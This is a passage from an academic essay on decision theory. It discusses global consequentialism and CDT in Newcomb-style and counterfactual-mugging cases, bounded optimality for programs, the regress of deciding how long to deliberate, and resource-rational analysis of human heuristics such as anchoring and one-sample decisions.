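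Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, argues that we gain nothing from this extra "ought". When a global consequentialist says that someone ought to have compassionate motives, an act consequentialist can usually say that she ought to develop them. Ord had raised the difficulty that developing a motive takes time. Thornley's example is Sarah, a doctor who kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients, in a case where act consequentialism implies that she acts rightly. It is too late for her to become compassionate. But Thornley says an act consequentialist can still explain our unease, because only a very ruthless person would do this, and a ruthless person has probably acted wrongly on many ordinary occasions and will again.

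Newcomb's problem supports Thornley on guidance. Suppose the scan starts in one minute and the clinic needs a day to turn someone into a one-boxer. Under global CDT, a two-boxer ought to be a one-boxer, but nothing she can do will make her one in time. If the clinic could convert her in thirty seconds, R_CDT alone would imply that she ought to go to the clinic. McElwee, in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, similarly thinks that consequentialist claims about things other than acts are most plausible when read as claims about reasons for action.

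### When nobody can comply with both verdicts

Robert Adams raised the main objection to this kind of view in 1976, with a story about a man called Jack visiting Chartres cathedral. Jack will enjoy the day most if his only motive is to see as much as he can. With that motive he will stay too late, looking at dull corners when he should be finding a hotel. So the best motive leads to an act that isn't the best.

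To derive an inconsistency from this, a critic needs two more principles. One is *agglomeration*, which says that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. The other is that you ought to do something only if you can. If Jack ought to have the best motive and ought to leave early, the two principles imply that he can do both, but by hypothesis he can't.

Bart Streumer raised an objection of this kind in 2003 to a restricted form of global consequentialism. Campbell Brown replied in 2005 that it relied on agglomeration. Streumer agreed, but denied that giving up agglomeration would be enough to save the view. One reason to side with Streumer is a principle of Kiesewetter's that *Transmission Failures* (2016) calls *joint satisfiability*. According to this principle, if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, she can do both. Kiesewetter means the "ought" that concludes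 deliberation. Anyone who believes that she ought, in this sense, to do something is rationally committed to intending to do it. If she believed this of two acts that she couldn't both perform, she would be committed to two intentions that couldn't both succeed, whether or not "oughts" agglomerate.

Greaves has defended global consequentialism against the charge of inconsistency, but in *Global consequentialism* (2020) also finds it unclear whether the theory improves on simply stressing how good or bad the consequences of motives and procedures are. That modest view avoids the problem because "this motive is best" and "that act is right" are not two instructions.

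The objection applies only if the disposition determines what the agent does. If an agent disposed to one-box can still take both boxes, she can have the right disposition, do the right act, and leave with $1,001,000, though few agents will do this if the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she can't take both, a defender of global CDT can respond in several ways.

Gitlesen (2016), in *Doing the Best We Can't*, develops Elinor Mason's reply that, since "ought" implies "can", no one ought both to have the best motives and to do an act that those motives rule out. Parfit objected that on this view, if our motives always determine our acts, no one would ever have acted wrongly, because no one could ever have acted better. Gitlesen accepts part of this objection, and allows that psychopaths who can't respond to moral considerations may never do anything wrong. A believer in R_CDT who adopted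 this reply would have to stop calling the committed one-boxer's choice irrational, which was the verdict she wanted to keep.

Another reply is that leaving early isn't Jack's best act. To leave, he would need a more calculating motive, and acquiring it would spoil his afternoon, so leaving would be worse for him than it looked. This works for Jack because the new motive would affect him from then on. It doesn't help a causal decision theorist. By the time the one-boxer chooses, the money is already in the box or it isn't, so acquiring a two-boxer's disposition at that point would lose her nothing. She could count the missing million against taking both boxes only by reasoning that, if she took both, the scan would have found a two-boxer, and causal decision theory doesn't allow that reasoning.

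Fred Feldman's version of global consequentialism avoids the conflict by ranking whole lives. As Ord explains it, as of a given time, a person ought to do whatever she does in all the best lives still open to her. Her motives and acts can't conflict, because they belong to the same life. If the clinic's operation is irreversible, as of the day before the scan she ought to have it and leave the $1,000 behind. But if it turns out the next day that she can still take both boxes, as of that moment she ought to take both.

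Following Feldman's theory can also be risky. Ord imagines a plan that will do slightly more good than a safe alternative if the agent resists every temptation along the way, but will cause a disaster if she gives in even once. She could resist, but almost certainly won't. On Feldman's theory she ought to choose the plan, because the best life open to her includes it.

### Parfit's version and blameless wrongdoing

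A believer in R_CDT can't remove the conflict by giving up the global theory and assessing only acts. Parfit showed that the conflict still arises, because acquiring a disposition is itself an act. If people can change their dispositions, they can't always do what the self-interest theory calls rational. Someone who maximises with all her other acts has acted irrationally by not acquiring the better disposition, but if she acquires it, some of her later acts will be irrational.

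The clinic shows this in figures. The operation costs $100, the scan is tomorrow, and R_CDT is the standard throughout.

| | Decision about the clinic | Choice of boxes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes, then takes one box | Right | Wrong | $989,900 |
| Stays away, then takes both | Wrong | Right | $11,000 |
| Goes, then takes both | Right | Right | $990,900, but the operation prevents it |

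She will make one mistake whatever she does, but staying away from the clinic costs her $978,900, while leaving money on the table costs her only $1,000. Parfit says that people in this position must do the best they can, which here means going to the clinic.

He doesn't think this violates the principle that "ought" implies "can". Only her own disposition stops the one-boxer from taking both boxes, and in the sense of "can" that matters for "ought", a person can do something if nothing stops her except her desires or dispositions. He argues that the principle is compatible with determinism only if it is read this way. On the same reading, the last row of the table is possible for her, so joint satisfiability holds too. But this sense of "possible" is of little use to someone deciding whether to have the operation, since she knows that the last row won't happen.

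Parfit excused Clare for favouring her own child because it would be wrong for her to lose the love that led her to do it. A defender of R_CDT can compare the one-boxer's choice to this *blameless wrongdoing* and call it irrational but not open to criticism. Chappell's demon example shows that a useful motive doesn't always excuse the act it leads to, but the one-boxer has a better excuse because she hurts nobody.

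Still, people offer excuses after they have acted. If she is standing in front of the boxes wondering what to do, it doesn't help her to hear that she will be excused for choosing wrongly. And a believer in R_FDT will say that she needs no excuse, because she is choosing correctly.

### Commitment theory

Schmied's July 2026 essay separates the questions differently. Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Decision theory still determines which choices are rational, while *commitment theory* is the study of what this commitment covers and how people should "force [their] future selves to be irrational". Someone who has made the commitment will refuse blackmailers and pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, as FDT recommends, without having to believe that these acts are rational.

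Unlike MacAskill's theory, this proposal gives a single instruction that covers every situation. It also resembles Meacham's cohesive decision theory, but Meacham calls the resulting acts rational. Schmied describes keeping the commitment as a kind of loyalty to your past self, like getting up early because you told yourself to the night before.

The great commitment could in principle have the same limits as son-of-CDT, which ignores predictions made before the agent adopted it. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has studied people's earlier selves closely enough to predict whether they would make the commitment or adopt FDT outright. That is plausible for blackmail by strangers, but it would not help Soares and Fallenstein's trading program.

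Schmied's test case against global CDT is *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Under global CDT, if you know about the game before the toss, you should become disposed to pay if the coin lands tails. Yet once it has landed tails, the right act is to refuse, because paying loses you $100 and brings you nothing.

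Schmied thinks that global CDT fails when the outcome was settled in advance. Suppose the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and pays out if the digit is even. The digit is odd. Once you learn this, you leave the even case out of your calculation, whether you are assessing an act or a whole disposition. You will therefore value being a payer at −$100 and see no reason to be one.

The fixed outcome is less important here than Schmied suggests. If you don't yet know the digit, you can give each case a probability of one half, and becoming a payer is still worth $4,950. If you know that an ordinary coin has landed tails, becoming a payer is worth −$100, just as it is once you know the digit. The value depends on whether you choose your disposition before or after you learn the result. A fixed outcome makes a difference only to someone who assesses dispositions by objective chances,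 because the digit never had a chance of being even.

Schmied's other complaint is stronger. People can't form a disposition for every strange offer they might receive, and if someone hears of the game only after the coin has landed, every evaluation global CDT makes favors refusing. A defender could answer that she should already have acquired a general disposition to do what she would have wanted to commit to. Global CDT supports acquiring this disposition for games whose results she doesn't yet know, but with an exception for any result she already knows, since paying in those cases would only cost her money.

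The great commitment has no such exception, and this makes it harder to justify. Suppose you learned the digit at school, long before you had heard of predictors. Committing to pay on odd would never have looked profitable to you. The commitment "would have been good" only according to probabilities that you never had, or had only before you knew any mathematics. UDT and Meacham's theory openly rely on such probabilities. Schmied presents the great commitment as one that everyone should make because it is good by definition, but a believer in R_CDT who knows the digit has no reason to include this case in the commitment.

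Schmied doesn't ultimately accept the division of labour either. A reader remarked that the best algorithm need not output the rational act, a point familiar from the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied disagreed, and thinks defenders of FDT and UDT are right to claim that the act itself is correct but haven't explained why. The essay opens a series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, in which Schmied goes on to argue for the metaphysical claims he thinks the explanation requires.

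### What the separation settles

Judging acts and procedures separately answers the complaint that R_CDT contradicts itself, and it lets the clinic's customer compare how bad her two possible mistakes would be. It also ends some practical disagreements. For example, followers of CDT and FDT can agree that parents should raise trustworthy children.

Judging acts and procedures separately can't show which theory is right, because MacAskill's definition leaves open how to measure expected utility. If the scan took place yesterday and the predictor foresaw whether the agent would visit the clinic, going there today has an evidential expected utility $978,900 higher than staying away, but a causal expected utility $1,100 lower. Global EDT and global CDT therefore disagree about which disposition she should have, for the same reason that EDT and CDT disagree about which boxes she should take.

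## Bounded optimality as a standard for programs

The comparisons between one-boxers and two-boxers leave out the time and computation that thinking takes, whether they measure expected utility causally or evidentially. MacAskill expected the best procedure to depend on the agent's computing power, but in these comparisons the recommendation is the same for a slow agent and a fast one.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins with a puzzle that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. So to comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for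 the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

### Substantive, procedural and Type II rationality

Herbert Simon had been working on a more general version of this problem since the 1950s. He introduced the term "bounded rationality", which now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour *substantively rational* if it suits the agent's goals in her circumstances, and *procedurally rational* if it results from appropriate deliberation. He associated the first with economics and the second with psychology, and remarked that the two fields seldom communicated.

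A bet on the digit of π is substantively rational if the bettor guesses correctly, even by luck. Declining the bet because the digit would take a week to compute is procedurally rational, even if the bet would have won. Procedural rationality is itself a standard for assessing ways of choosing, so Simon's distinction is not quite the one between a criterion and a procedure.

Simon mostly studied "satisficing", in which an agent searches until she finds an option that meets a level she set in advance. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good gave a more general account of what makes deliberation appropriate. He used "Type I" for ordinary maximising of expected utility and "Type II" for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A Type II agent would compute the digit only if the expected gain were greater than the cost of computing it.

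### Four notions of a rational agent

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), thought that Good's definition left it unclear what the agent is supposed to maximise over. They distinguished four notions:

- A *perfectly rational* agent takes the act with the highest expected utility at every instant, with no delay for thinking.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the act that would have been best when she started thinking.
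- A *metalevel rational* agent carries out, for each decision, whichever computation leads to the best result once its cost is included. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Type II rationality.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent has a program that does at least as well as any other program her machine could run in her environment.

A small example separates them. An agent repeatedly has to pick from a set of options, of which the best is worth 1 and the others nothing. Each second of delay costs 0.03. Her machine can run two programs. A quick rule takes one second and picks the best option 80% of the time, while a full search takes ten seconds and always picks it. Their average values are:

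Quick rule: 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.03 = 0.77

Full search: 1 × 1 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.70

| | What the agent does | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Picks the best option at once | 1 |
| Calculative rationality | Always runs the full search | 0.70 |
| Metalevel rationality | Runs the full search only when the quick rule would fail | 0.916 |
| Bounded optimality | Always runs the quick rule | 0.77 |

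No program on this machine can earn 1, because none finds the best option instantly. The full search is calculatively rational but too slow. Russell and Subramanian say a calculatively rational chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its move.

The metalevel figure, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.916, comes from using the quick rule in the 80% of cases where it works and the full search in the rest. But the agent can't do this unless she knows beforehand when the quick rule will fail, and finding out takes time. If a test could tell her in one second, testing first would bring her 0.886 on average, and the test would be worth adding to her program. If the test took five seconds, her average would be 0.766, slightly less than with the quick rule alone.

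Such a test is a form of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. Chess programs use a simple version of it when they limit how far ahead they search. Under bounded optimality, metareasoning is worth doing when its benefits outweigh the resources it uses, as with any other computation. Metalevel rationality does not count those resources, and Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best computation can be harder than the original problem. They acknowledge that Good may have been thinking of the design of whole agents, which would put his view closer to theirs.

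Russell reviewed these shifts again in a 1997 paper and a later update, arguing that bounded optimality is closer to our informal idea of intelligence than its predecessors are.

### The definition

Russell and Subramanian first define an *agent function*, which assigns an act to every possible history of the agent's perceptions. It resembles a policy, but it also covers the moments when the agent is still thinking and her act may be to do nothing. Two agents who always reach the same answer therefore have different agent functions if one takes longer.

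A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions. For most machines in most environments, however, no program produces that function. So Russell and Subramanian compare only programs that the machine can run:

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and l is one of them. Agent(l, M) is the agent function produced when M runs l. An environment E consists of a starting state, a rule for how each state and act lead to the next state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. The term effects(Agent(l, M), E) stands for the whole history of states that follows when the agent is placed in E, and U is the value of that history. **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, and p(E) is the probability of each. V is therefore the expected utility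 of running a program rather than of performing an act.

The utility function belongs to whoever is designing or assessing the agent. The program need not contain it, or calculate anything with it.

A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, most of which don't play legal chess. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would not be bounded-optimal, because it would run out of time. Russell and Subramanian do not say which program is best.

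### Deadlines and the mail sorter

They do identify the optimal program for some much simpler machines. Each machine has a list of decision procedures. Procedure i takes time tᵢ and recommends an act with expected value qᵢ. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When the program stops or time runs out, the machine performs the act recommended by the best procedure it has completed.

If each second of computation reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the optimal program is the single procedure with the highest qᵢ − c × tᵢ. By this measure, the procedure that scores 0.77 is better than the one that scores 0.70. Running the quick rule and then the full search would yield only 1 − 11 × 0.03 = 0.67, because the agent would spend time on the quick rule and then ignore its answer. If the agent instead faces a known deadline, the optimal program is the best procedure that finishes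 in time.

A sequence can be better when the deadline is unknown. Suppose delay carries no penalty, but the agent must act on a signal that is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 seconds. If she has no answer when it comes, she gets nothing.

Quick rule alone: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

Full search alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

Quick rule, then full search: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.85

With both, she has a fair answer after one second and a perfect one after eleven.

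Russell and Subramanian apply this to a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and sends each letter to a bin. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine must finish with each one before the next arrives. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a missorted one nothing, and the machine can reject a letter it hasn't had time to read. They simulated a choice among 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds, with the slower ones more accurate. The best sequence of networks did about 7% better, without extra computing power, than the best single network when around six letters arrived a minute, the most productive rate for both. The sequence also performed much better when the intervals between letters became more irregular.

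Few realistic machines are simple enough for exact results like these, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

V* is the value a program gets in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. So the program may do worse than the best program on the present machine, but a fixed increase in speed would make up the difference, however complex the environment becomes. Computer scientists allow similar slack when they call a sorting method efficient even if another is twice as fast. A chess program that needs a machine 10⁵⁰ times faster is not much use, so the standard is only interesting if k is fairly small.

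With this slack, a single program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. Suppose the signal comes after t seconds. The first program in this sequence with a deadline of at least t seconds has a deadline of less than 2t seconds, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4t seconds in total. A machine four times as fast will finish them before the signal.

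### Optimal programs and mistaken acts

The quick rule is the optimal program in the first example, but one in five of its choices is not the best act. Those choices are wrong by the standard of perfect rationality. The full search finds the best option by calculation alone, so the agent already has enough information to identify it, whereas the rescuers' mistakes in the miners case came from missing information.

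Bounded optimality doesn't settle whether those acts are right. A follower of Bales can call them mistakes produced by a good method, while someone who accepts something like the Inheritance Principle can call them right. Russell and Subramanian don't take a side. They compare their proposal to the move from act to rule utilitarianism, but they assess programs for a practical reason: "it is over programs that designers have control."

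The standard also doesn't require a program to work out that it is optimal. This matters because the time spent working it out can reduce the agent's payoff. Suppose the agent spends three seconds comparing the quick rule with the full search, which reduces her payoff by 0.09, and correctly chooses the quick rule. On average she gets 0.77 − 0.09 = 0.68, less than if she had started the full search straight away.

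### Deciding how to decide

She could have asked first whether the comparison was worth making, but that would have taken time too. Bales's critics found the same regress in act utilitarianism. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), a survey of the subject for economists, sets it out as a series of problems:

P: choose the act X that makes the payoff Π(X) as large as possible.

F(P): choose the amount of thinking T that makes E{Π[X(T)]} − C × T as large as possible.

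X(T) is the act the agent arrives at after T units of thought, and C is the cost of each unit. F(P) adds the cost of thinking to P, but solving F(P) also takes thought. Including that cost gives a third problem, F²(P), and so on.

In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect decision", in which an agent thinks until the cost of a little more thought equals its expected benefit. Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve a problem P should be able to solve F(P), the problem of how much to think about P, which will often be more complicated. People might learn roughly how long to think if they faced many similar problems that all called for the same amount of thought, but he considers these conditions delicate. Since F(P) also takes thought, the same question arises again, and he concludes that something other than optimising, such as learning or adaptation, has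 to end the regress. He advises economists to study P and F(P) and ignore the further problems.

Lipman thinks the regress does less damage. In one of his examples, you can take a certain $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You have all the information you need, but you don't know what follows from it. Lipman represents this by letting you treat both answers as possible, although one is mathematically impossible. You then have further options, such as testing the number on a computer, and you may be unsure how long the test would take. You may have ways to find that out, and be unsure about those too.

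Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the options she has once every way of reducing that uncertainty is included. Lipman looks for a *fixed point*, a set for which

O = D(U(O))

Such a set already includes every way she has of improving her choice among its members, so there is no further level to consider. Going up one level at a time generally doesn't reach a fixed point, even after infinitely many steps, because at each level the agent can investigate only the levels below, and after all the finite levels there are new procedures that draw on every one of them. But Lipman proves that if the construction continues far enough beyond the finite levels, it reaches one, provided there is a limit to how much a single computation can reveal. An economist, not the agent, carries out this construction, to show that one can consistently describe her as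 choosing the best procedure.

However, by "best" Lipman means best in the agent's own opinion, which may be badly wrong. If she thinks the quick rule works only half the time, she will value it at 0.47 and run the full search, worth 0.70, instead. She is then optimal in Lipman's model but not in Russell and Subramanian's. Lipman also acknowledges that his proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, or where the agent's opinions come from. Conlisk doubted that a limited agent could consistently be described as optimising. Lipman shows that the regress doesn't rule this out, but his proof doesn't help an agent decide how long to think.

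A standard applied from outside avoids the regress more simply. V counts all the time that passes before the agent acts, whether she spends it thinking about her options, about how to think about them, or about whether to think about them at all. The program that compares the two methods for three seconds is just another program, with a value of 0.68. A program that first decides whether to compare them also has a value. One of the programs can be the best even if nobody solves F(P), F²(P) and the rest.

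But somebody has to find that program, and the search takes time, so the regress returns for the designer. Like a utilitarian choosing rules of thumb, though, she only has to do her thinking once. Suppose it takes her an hour to discover that the quick rule is better, and that her time is worth as much as the agent's. The hour is then worth 3,600 × 0.03 = 108. The discovery gains 0.07 per decision, so the search is worthwhile only if the agent will use the rule for more than about 1,550 decisions.

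She may also settle for an approximation. Russell and Subramanian show that if she learns the procedures from experience, and both the procedures and her estimates of their quality are within 0.01 of the truth, her program will probably fall short of the optimum by no more than 0.03. In their model, though, the learning happens outside the agent. An agent who has to improve her own program while she uses it has to spend her own resources on the search, and she still has to start, as Conlisk points out, with some way of thinking that she hasn't shown to be optimal.

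### Optimal for which machine, and where?

A program is bounded-optimal only relative to a machine, the programs that machine can run and a set of environments, and a small change to any of these can change which program is optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the quick rule takes half a second and is worth 0.785, while the full search takes five seconds and is worth 0.85, so the full search is optimal. If the first machine could run a third program that took two seconds and was right 95% of the time, that program would be worth 0.89, more than either of the other two. With the original machine and programs, but in an environment where the quick rule works only 60% of the time, the rule is worth 0.57 and the full search is again optimal.

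I think the dependence on the machine is a strength, because a standard for limited agents has to take account of their limits. Nobody thinks a chess player has chosen badly just because a faster player would have chosen differently. The standard can be very lenient. If a machine is so slow that every program loses every game, then all programs are optimal on it. But the losses are then a reason to buy a better machine rather than to criticise the program.

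The choice of programs is more open to dispute. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is optimal only among sequences of the networks on their list, and a chip that could run other programs might do better with one of those. The choice is harder for people, because it is unclear which ways of thinking are available to someone who has never been taught them. Psychologists who apply a similar standard to human thought have to make assumptions about this.

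The choice of environments causes the most trouble. Suppose Dr. Jill has two risky drugs, A, which would cure John, and C, which would kill him. If the set of environments contains only John's actual case, the optimal program prescribes A without any deliberation. It is optimal only because it happens to contain the right answer, so the standard becomes the same as objective rightness. If the set also contains equally probable cases that look the same to Dr. Jill but in which C is the cure, the best program prescribes B. The probabilities p(E) therefore have to represent somebody's uncertainty, and the definition doesn't specify whose. A designer can use her own. Someone assessing Dr. Jill has to choose between Dr. Jill's beliefs, what her evidence supports, and how often each drug cures patients like John. The last option also requires deciding which patients count as like him.

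Asymptotic optimality makes the verdict depend less on the machine's speed, but it does not help with this problem. Demski's standard of prior value also faces it.

The definition also leaves out Newcomb's predictor, who reads the program and fills the box before play begins. Each environment starts in a fixed state and changes only through its own rules and the agent's acts, so the program can affect the outcome only through what the agent does and when. One could extend the definition by letting the starting state vary with l, but believers in R_CDT and R_UDT will disagree about whether that state should vary when the predictor scanned the engineer before she wrote the program.

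## Resource-rational analysis of human thinking

Russell and Subramanian could list every network their mail sorter might use, but psychologists who want to know whether people think as well as their brains allow have no such list and must infer what the brain can do largely from how people behave. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose a method for this in *Resource-rational analysis*. They call a mental strategy resource-rational if it best balances the quality of a person's choices against the time and effort spent thinking.

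For a person with brain B in a given environment, the resource-rational heuristic is

h* = the heuristic h in H_B with the highest E[U(result)] − E[cost]

H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can carry out. A heuristic's result may be a choice, a judgment or a change of belief. Its cost depends on how long it takes, how much memory or attention it uses, and what that time, memory and attention would be worth to the person elsewhere. For example, ten seconds of a surgeon's thought are worth more during an operation than at a bus stop.

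The formula comes from a version of bounded optimality for people, in which the best mind is the one that gives its owner the highest expected utility over her lifetime. Nobody could work that out, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes. The cost term represents what thinking now takes away from later decisions.

The formula is a criterion for assessing strategies, and Lieder and Griffiths don't expect anyone to choose by it. They think that people already have good heuristics for most decisions, through evolution, learning and childhood development. They contrast this with George Stigler's 1961 account of shopping, in which a buyer weighs the time spent comparing prices against the money she could save. A shopper who followed it exactly would have to solve a mathematical problem in her head, and Stigler leaves that effort out of the calculation. Lieder and Griffiths include it,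 so a simple strategy, such as comparing a few prices, will usually score best on their formula.

People also have limited information about their environment. Lieder and Griffiths therefore weaken the standard to the heuristic that does best on average across the environments compatible with what a person has learned directly, from others and through evolution. This settles whose uncertainty the probabilities represent, which Russell and Subramanian left open. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may be optimised for ancestral problems, such as finding one's way home, and so be poor at ten-digit numbers. The standard may then count someone's memory as rational even if they keep forgetting phone numbers, which is an odd result for a standard of rationality.

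### Five steps and a first guess

A resource-rational analysis goes as follows:

1. Describe a problem that the mind has to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which operations the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost, and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the strategy that makes the best trade.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions fail, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

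One application is to the *anchoring bias*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay too close to their first guess. Suppose someone wants to estimate the boiling point of water on a mountain, and the correct answer is 68°C. She starts from 100°C and adjusts downwards. Each adjustment halves her remaining error, but she loses 3 points for making it. She also loses a point for every degree by which her final answer is wrong.

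| Adjustments | Answer | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100°C | 32 |
| 1 | 84°C | 16 + 3 = 19 |
| 2 | 76°C | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| 3 | 72°C | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 4 | 70°C | 2 + 12 = 14 |

She should stop at 72°C, although this is still too close to her first guess. If she were in more of a hurry, so that each adjustment lost her 6 points, she should stop at 76°C. The analysis therefore predicts that people's estimates will be more biased toward their first guess when time matters more, and less biased when accuracy matters more.

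In the model that Lieder and his colleagues developed in 2018, the mind proposes adjustments to its estimate and accepts or rejects them at random, in a way that would eventually lead to the best answer given the person's evidence. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring biases are consistent with people making the optimal number of adjustments.

### Deciding from one sample

People can also decide by imagining possible outcomes, but they have to stop at some point. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that it can be best to stop after imagining just one. That may seem too few, since statisticians who estimate probabilities by random sampling often draw hundreds or thousands of samples.

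Suppose that on each round one of two levers pays $1. It is the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. A player has enough experience to imagine rounds with these frequencies, but she has never counted and doesn't know the odds. If she imagines one round and pulls the lever that pays in it, she will pull the left lever 70% of the time, and earn on average

One sample: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = $0.58

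If she imagines three rounds and goes with the majority, she will pull the left lever with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and earn

Three samples: 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = $0.614

The two extra samples together earn her 3.4 cents, so they are worth taking only if each costs less than about 1.7 cents. The first sample was worth much more, because without it she would pull a lever at random and earn $0.50. Even with unlimited samples, she could earn only $0.70.

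Each sample may simply use up time she could spend playing. If pulling a lever takes ten times as long as imagining a round, she earns 0.58 / 11 = 5.3 cents per unit of time with one sample and 0.614 / 13 = 4.7 cents with three, because the extra rounds she can play with one sample more than make up for her worse choices. Vul and colleagues' own assumptions give a more cautious result. Lieder and Griffiths report that, under those assumptions, one sample is best when carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it.

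This could explain a habit that psychologists call *probability matching*. People and other animals often choose an option about as often as it pays, even though they would earn more by always choosing the better one. A player who decides from one sample does this. She should take more samples as the stakes rise. If each sample costs 5 cents, one is best when the prize is $1, but nine are best when it is $10. With nine samples, she will pull the left lever 90% of the time. Experiments have found a shift from matching towards always choosing the better option as the rewards increase.

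Vul and colleagues drew on experiments in which groups of people looked more like ideal reasoners than their members did. In one, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories, A and B, and then classified new ones. The proportion who put each object in A almost perfectly matched the probability that it belonged there, as calculated by an ideal learner who weighs every possible rule. But individuals' answers across seven test objects suggested that each person had adopted only one or a few rules. If 70% of people adopt a rule that puts two objects in A, and the rest adopt one that puts both in B, 70% will put each object in A, although no one has weighed the two rules.

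In another experiment, people heard that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and predicted its total baking time. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times, and the individual answers were distributed much like the probabilities of the possible times. Michael Mozer and colleagues argued that two samples per person were enough to account for such data, and that someone who relies on two samples isn't reasoning as the ideal model does. People may rely on so few samples even if they can remember more than a couple of cakes. When Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess the same obscure quantity more than once, the errors in a person's guesses were independent, which suggests that people know more than they use for any one guess.

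Someone who relies on a few samples can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose she can pay $5 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000. The expected loss is $10, so she should pay, but if she imagines ten cases in proportion to their probability, there is a 99% chance that none will include the loss. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people's tendency to recall extreme events easily may be a rational use of limited time. This tendency could lead her to pay the $5, but also to overestimate how common disasters are.

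### How close people come

People can also stop too late. In some experiments, they earn points by judging, at their own pace, whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. The strategy that earns the most points per second is to add up the evidence until it favors one side by a certain amount. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than this strategy requires before they answer.

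Lieder and Griffiths also describe research on planning in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, although their steps matched those of the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Both can be true because quite different strategies can perform almost equally well. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that learning and evolution therefore put little pressure on people to adopt the best one.

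A study of gambling gives better evidence, because the theory predicted a strategy that nobody had described before. Participants chose between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew how likely each colour was, but had to click on a box to see what a bet would pay if that colour came up. The researchers used a computer to search for resource-rational strategies. For low-stakes choices in which one colour was much more likely than the rest, the computer found a strategy of looking only at what each bet pays for the most likely colour and taking the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy for such choices. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) has since covered the whole approach at book length.

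### What a good fit shows

Even if people were perfectly resource-rational, resource rationality would not thereby be the right standard, just as a survey in which everyone took both boxes would not settle Newcomb's problem. Lieder and Griffiths say their standard derives its authority from expected utility theory. Someone who rejects expected utility as a standard for choices can therefore accept all the experimental results and still reject resource rationality as a standard for thinking.

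Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely consistent about how much they claim. They call resource rationality a methodological device and say it isn't designed as a new standard for assessing people's judgments. But they also want psychologists to redefine "cognitive bias" as a violation of resource rationality, and Lieder (2020), summarising his doctoral thesis, redefines human rationality as using strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. In their reply to critics, they agree with Rahnev that the method's successes cannot prove that people are resource-rational, and say the successes show only that assuming they are is useful for discovering how people think.

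Another worry is that psychologists can choose the costs to fit the data. If the lever player takes one sample, a psychologist can say that her samples cost more than 1.7 cents, and if she takes three, that they cost less. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made a more general version of this complaint in a commentary, noting that resource-rational models assume a limit on time for decision-making, on storage for memory and on effort for language. They would prefer all the models to assume a single limit, on how much information a mental channel can carry.

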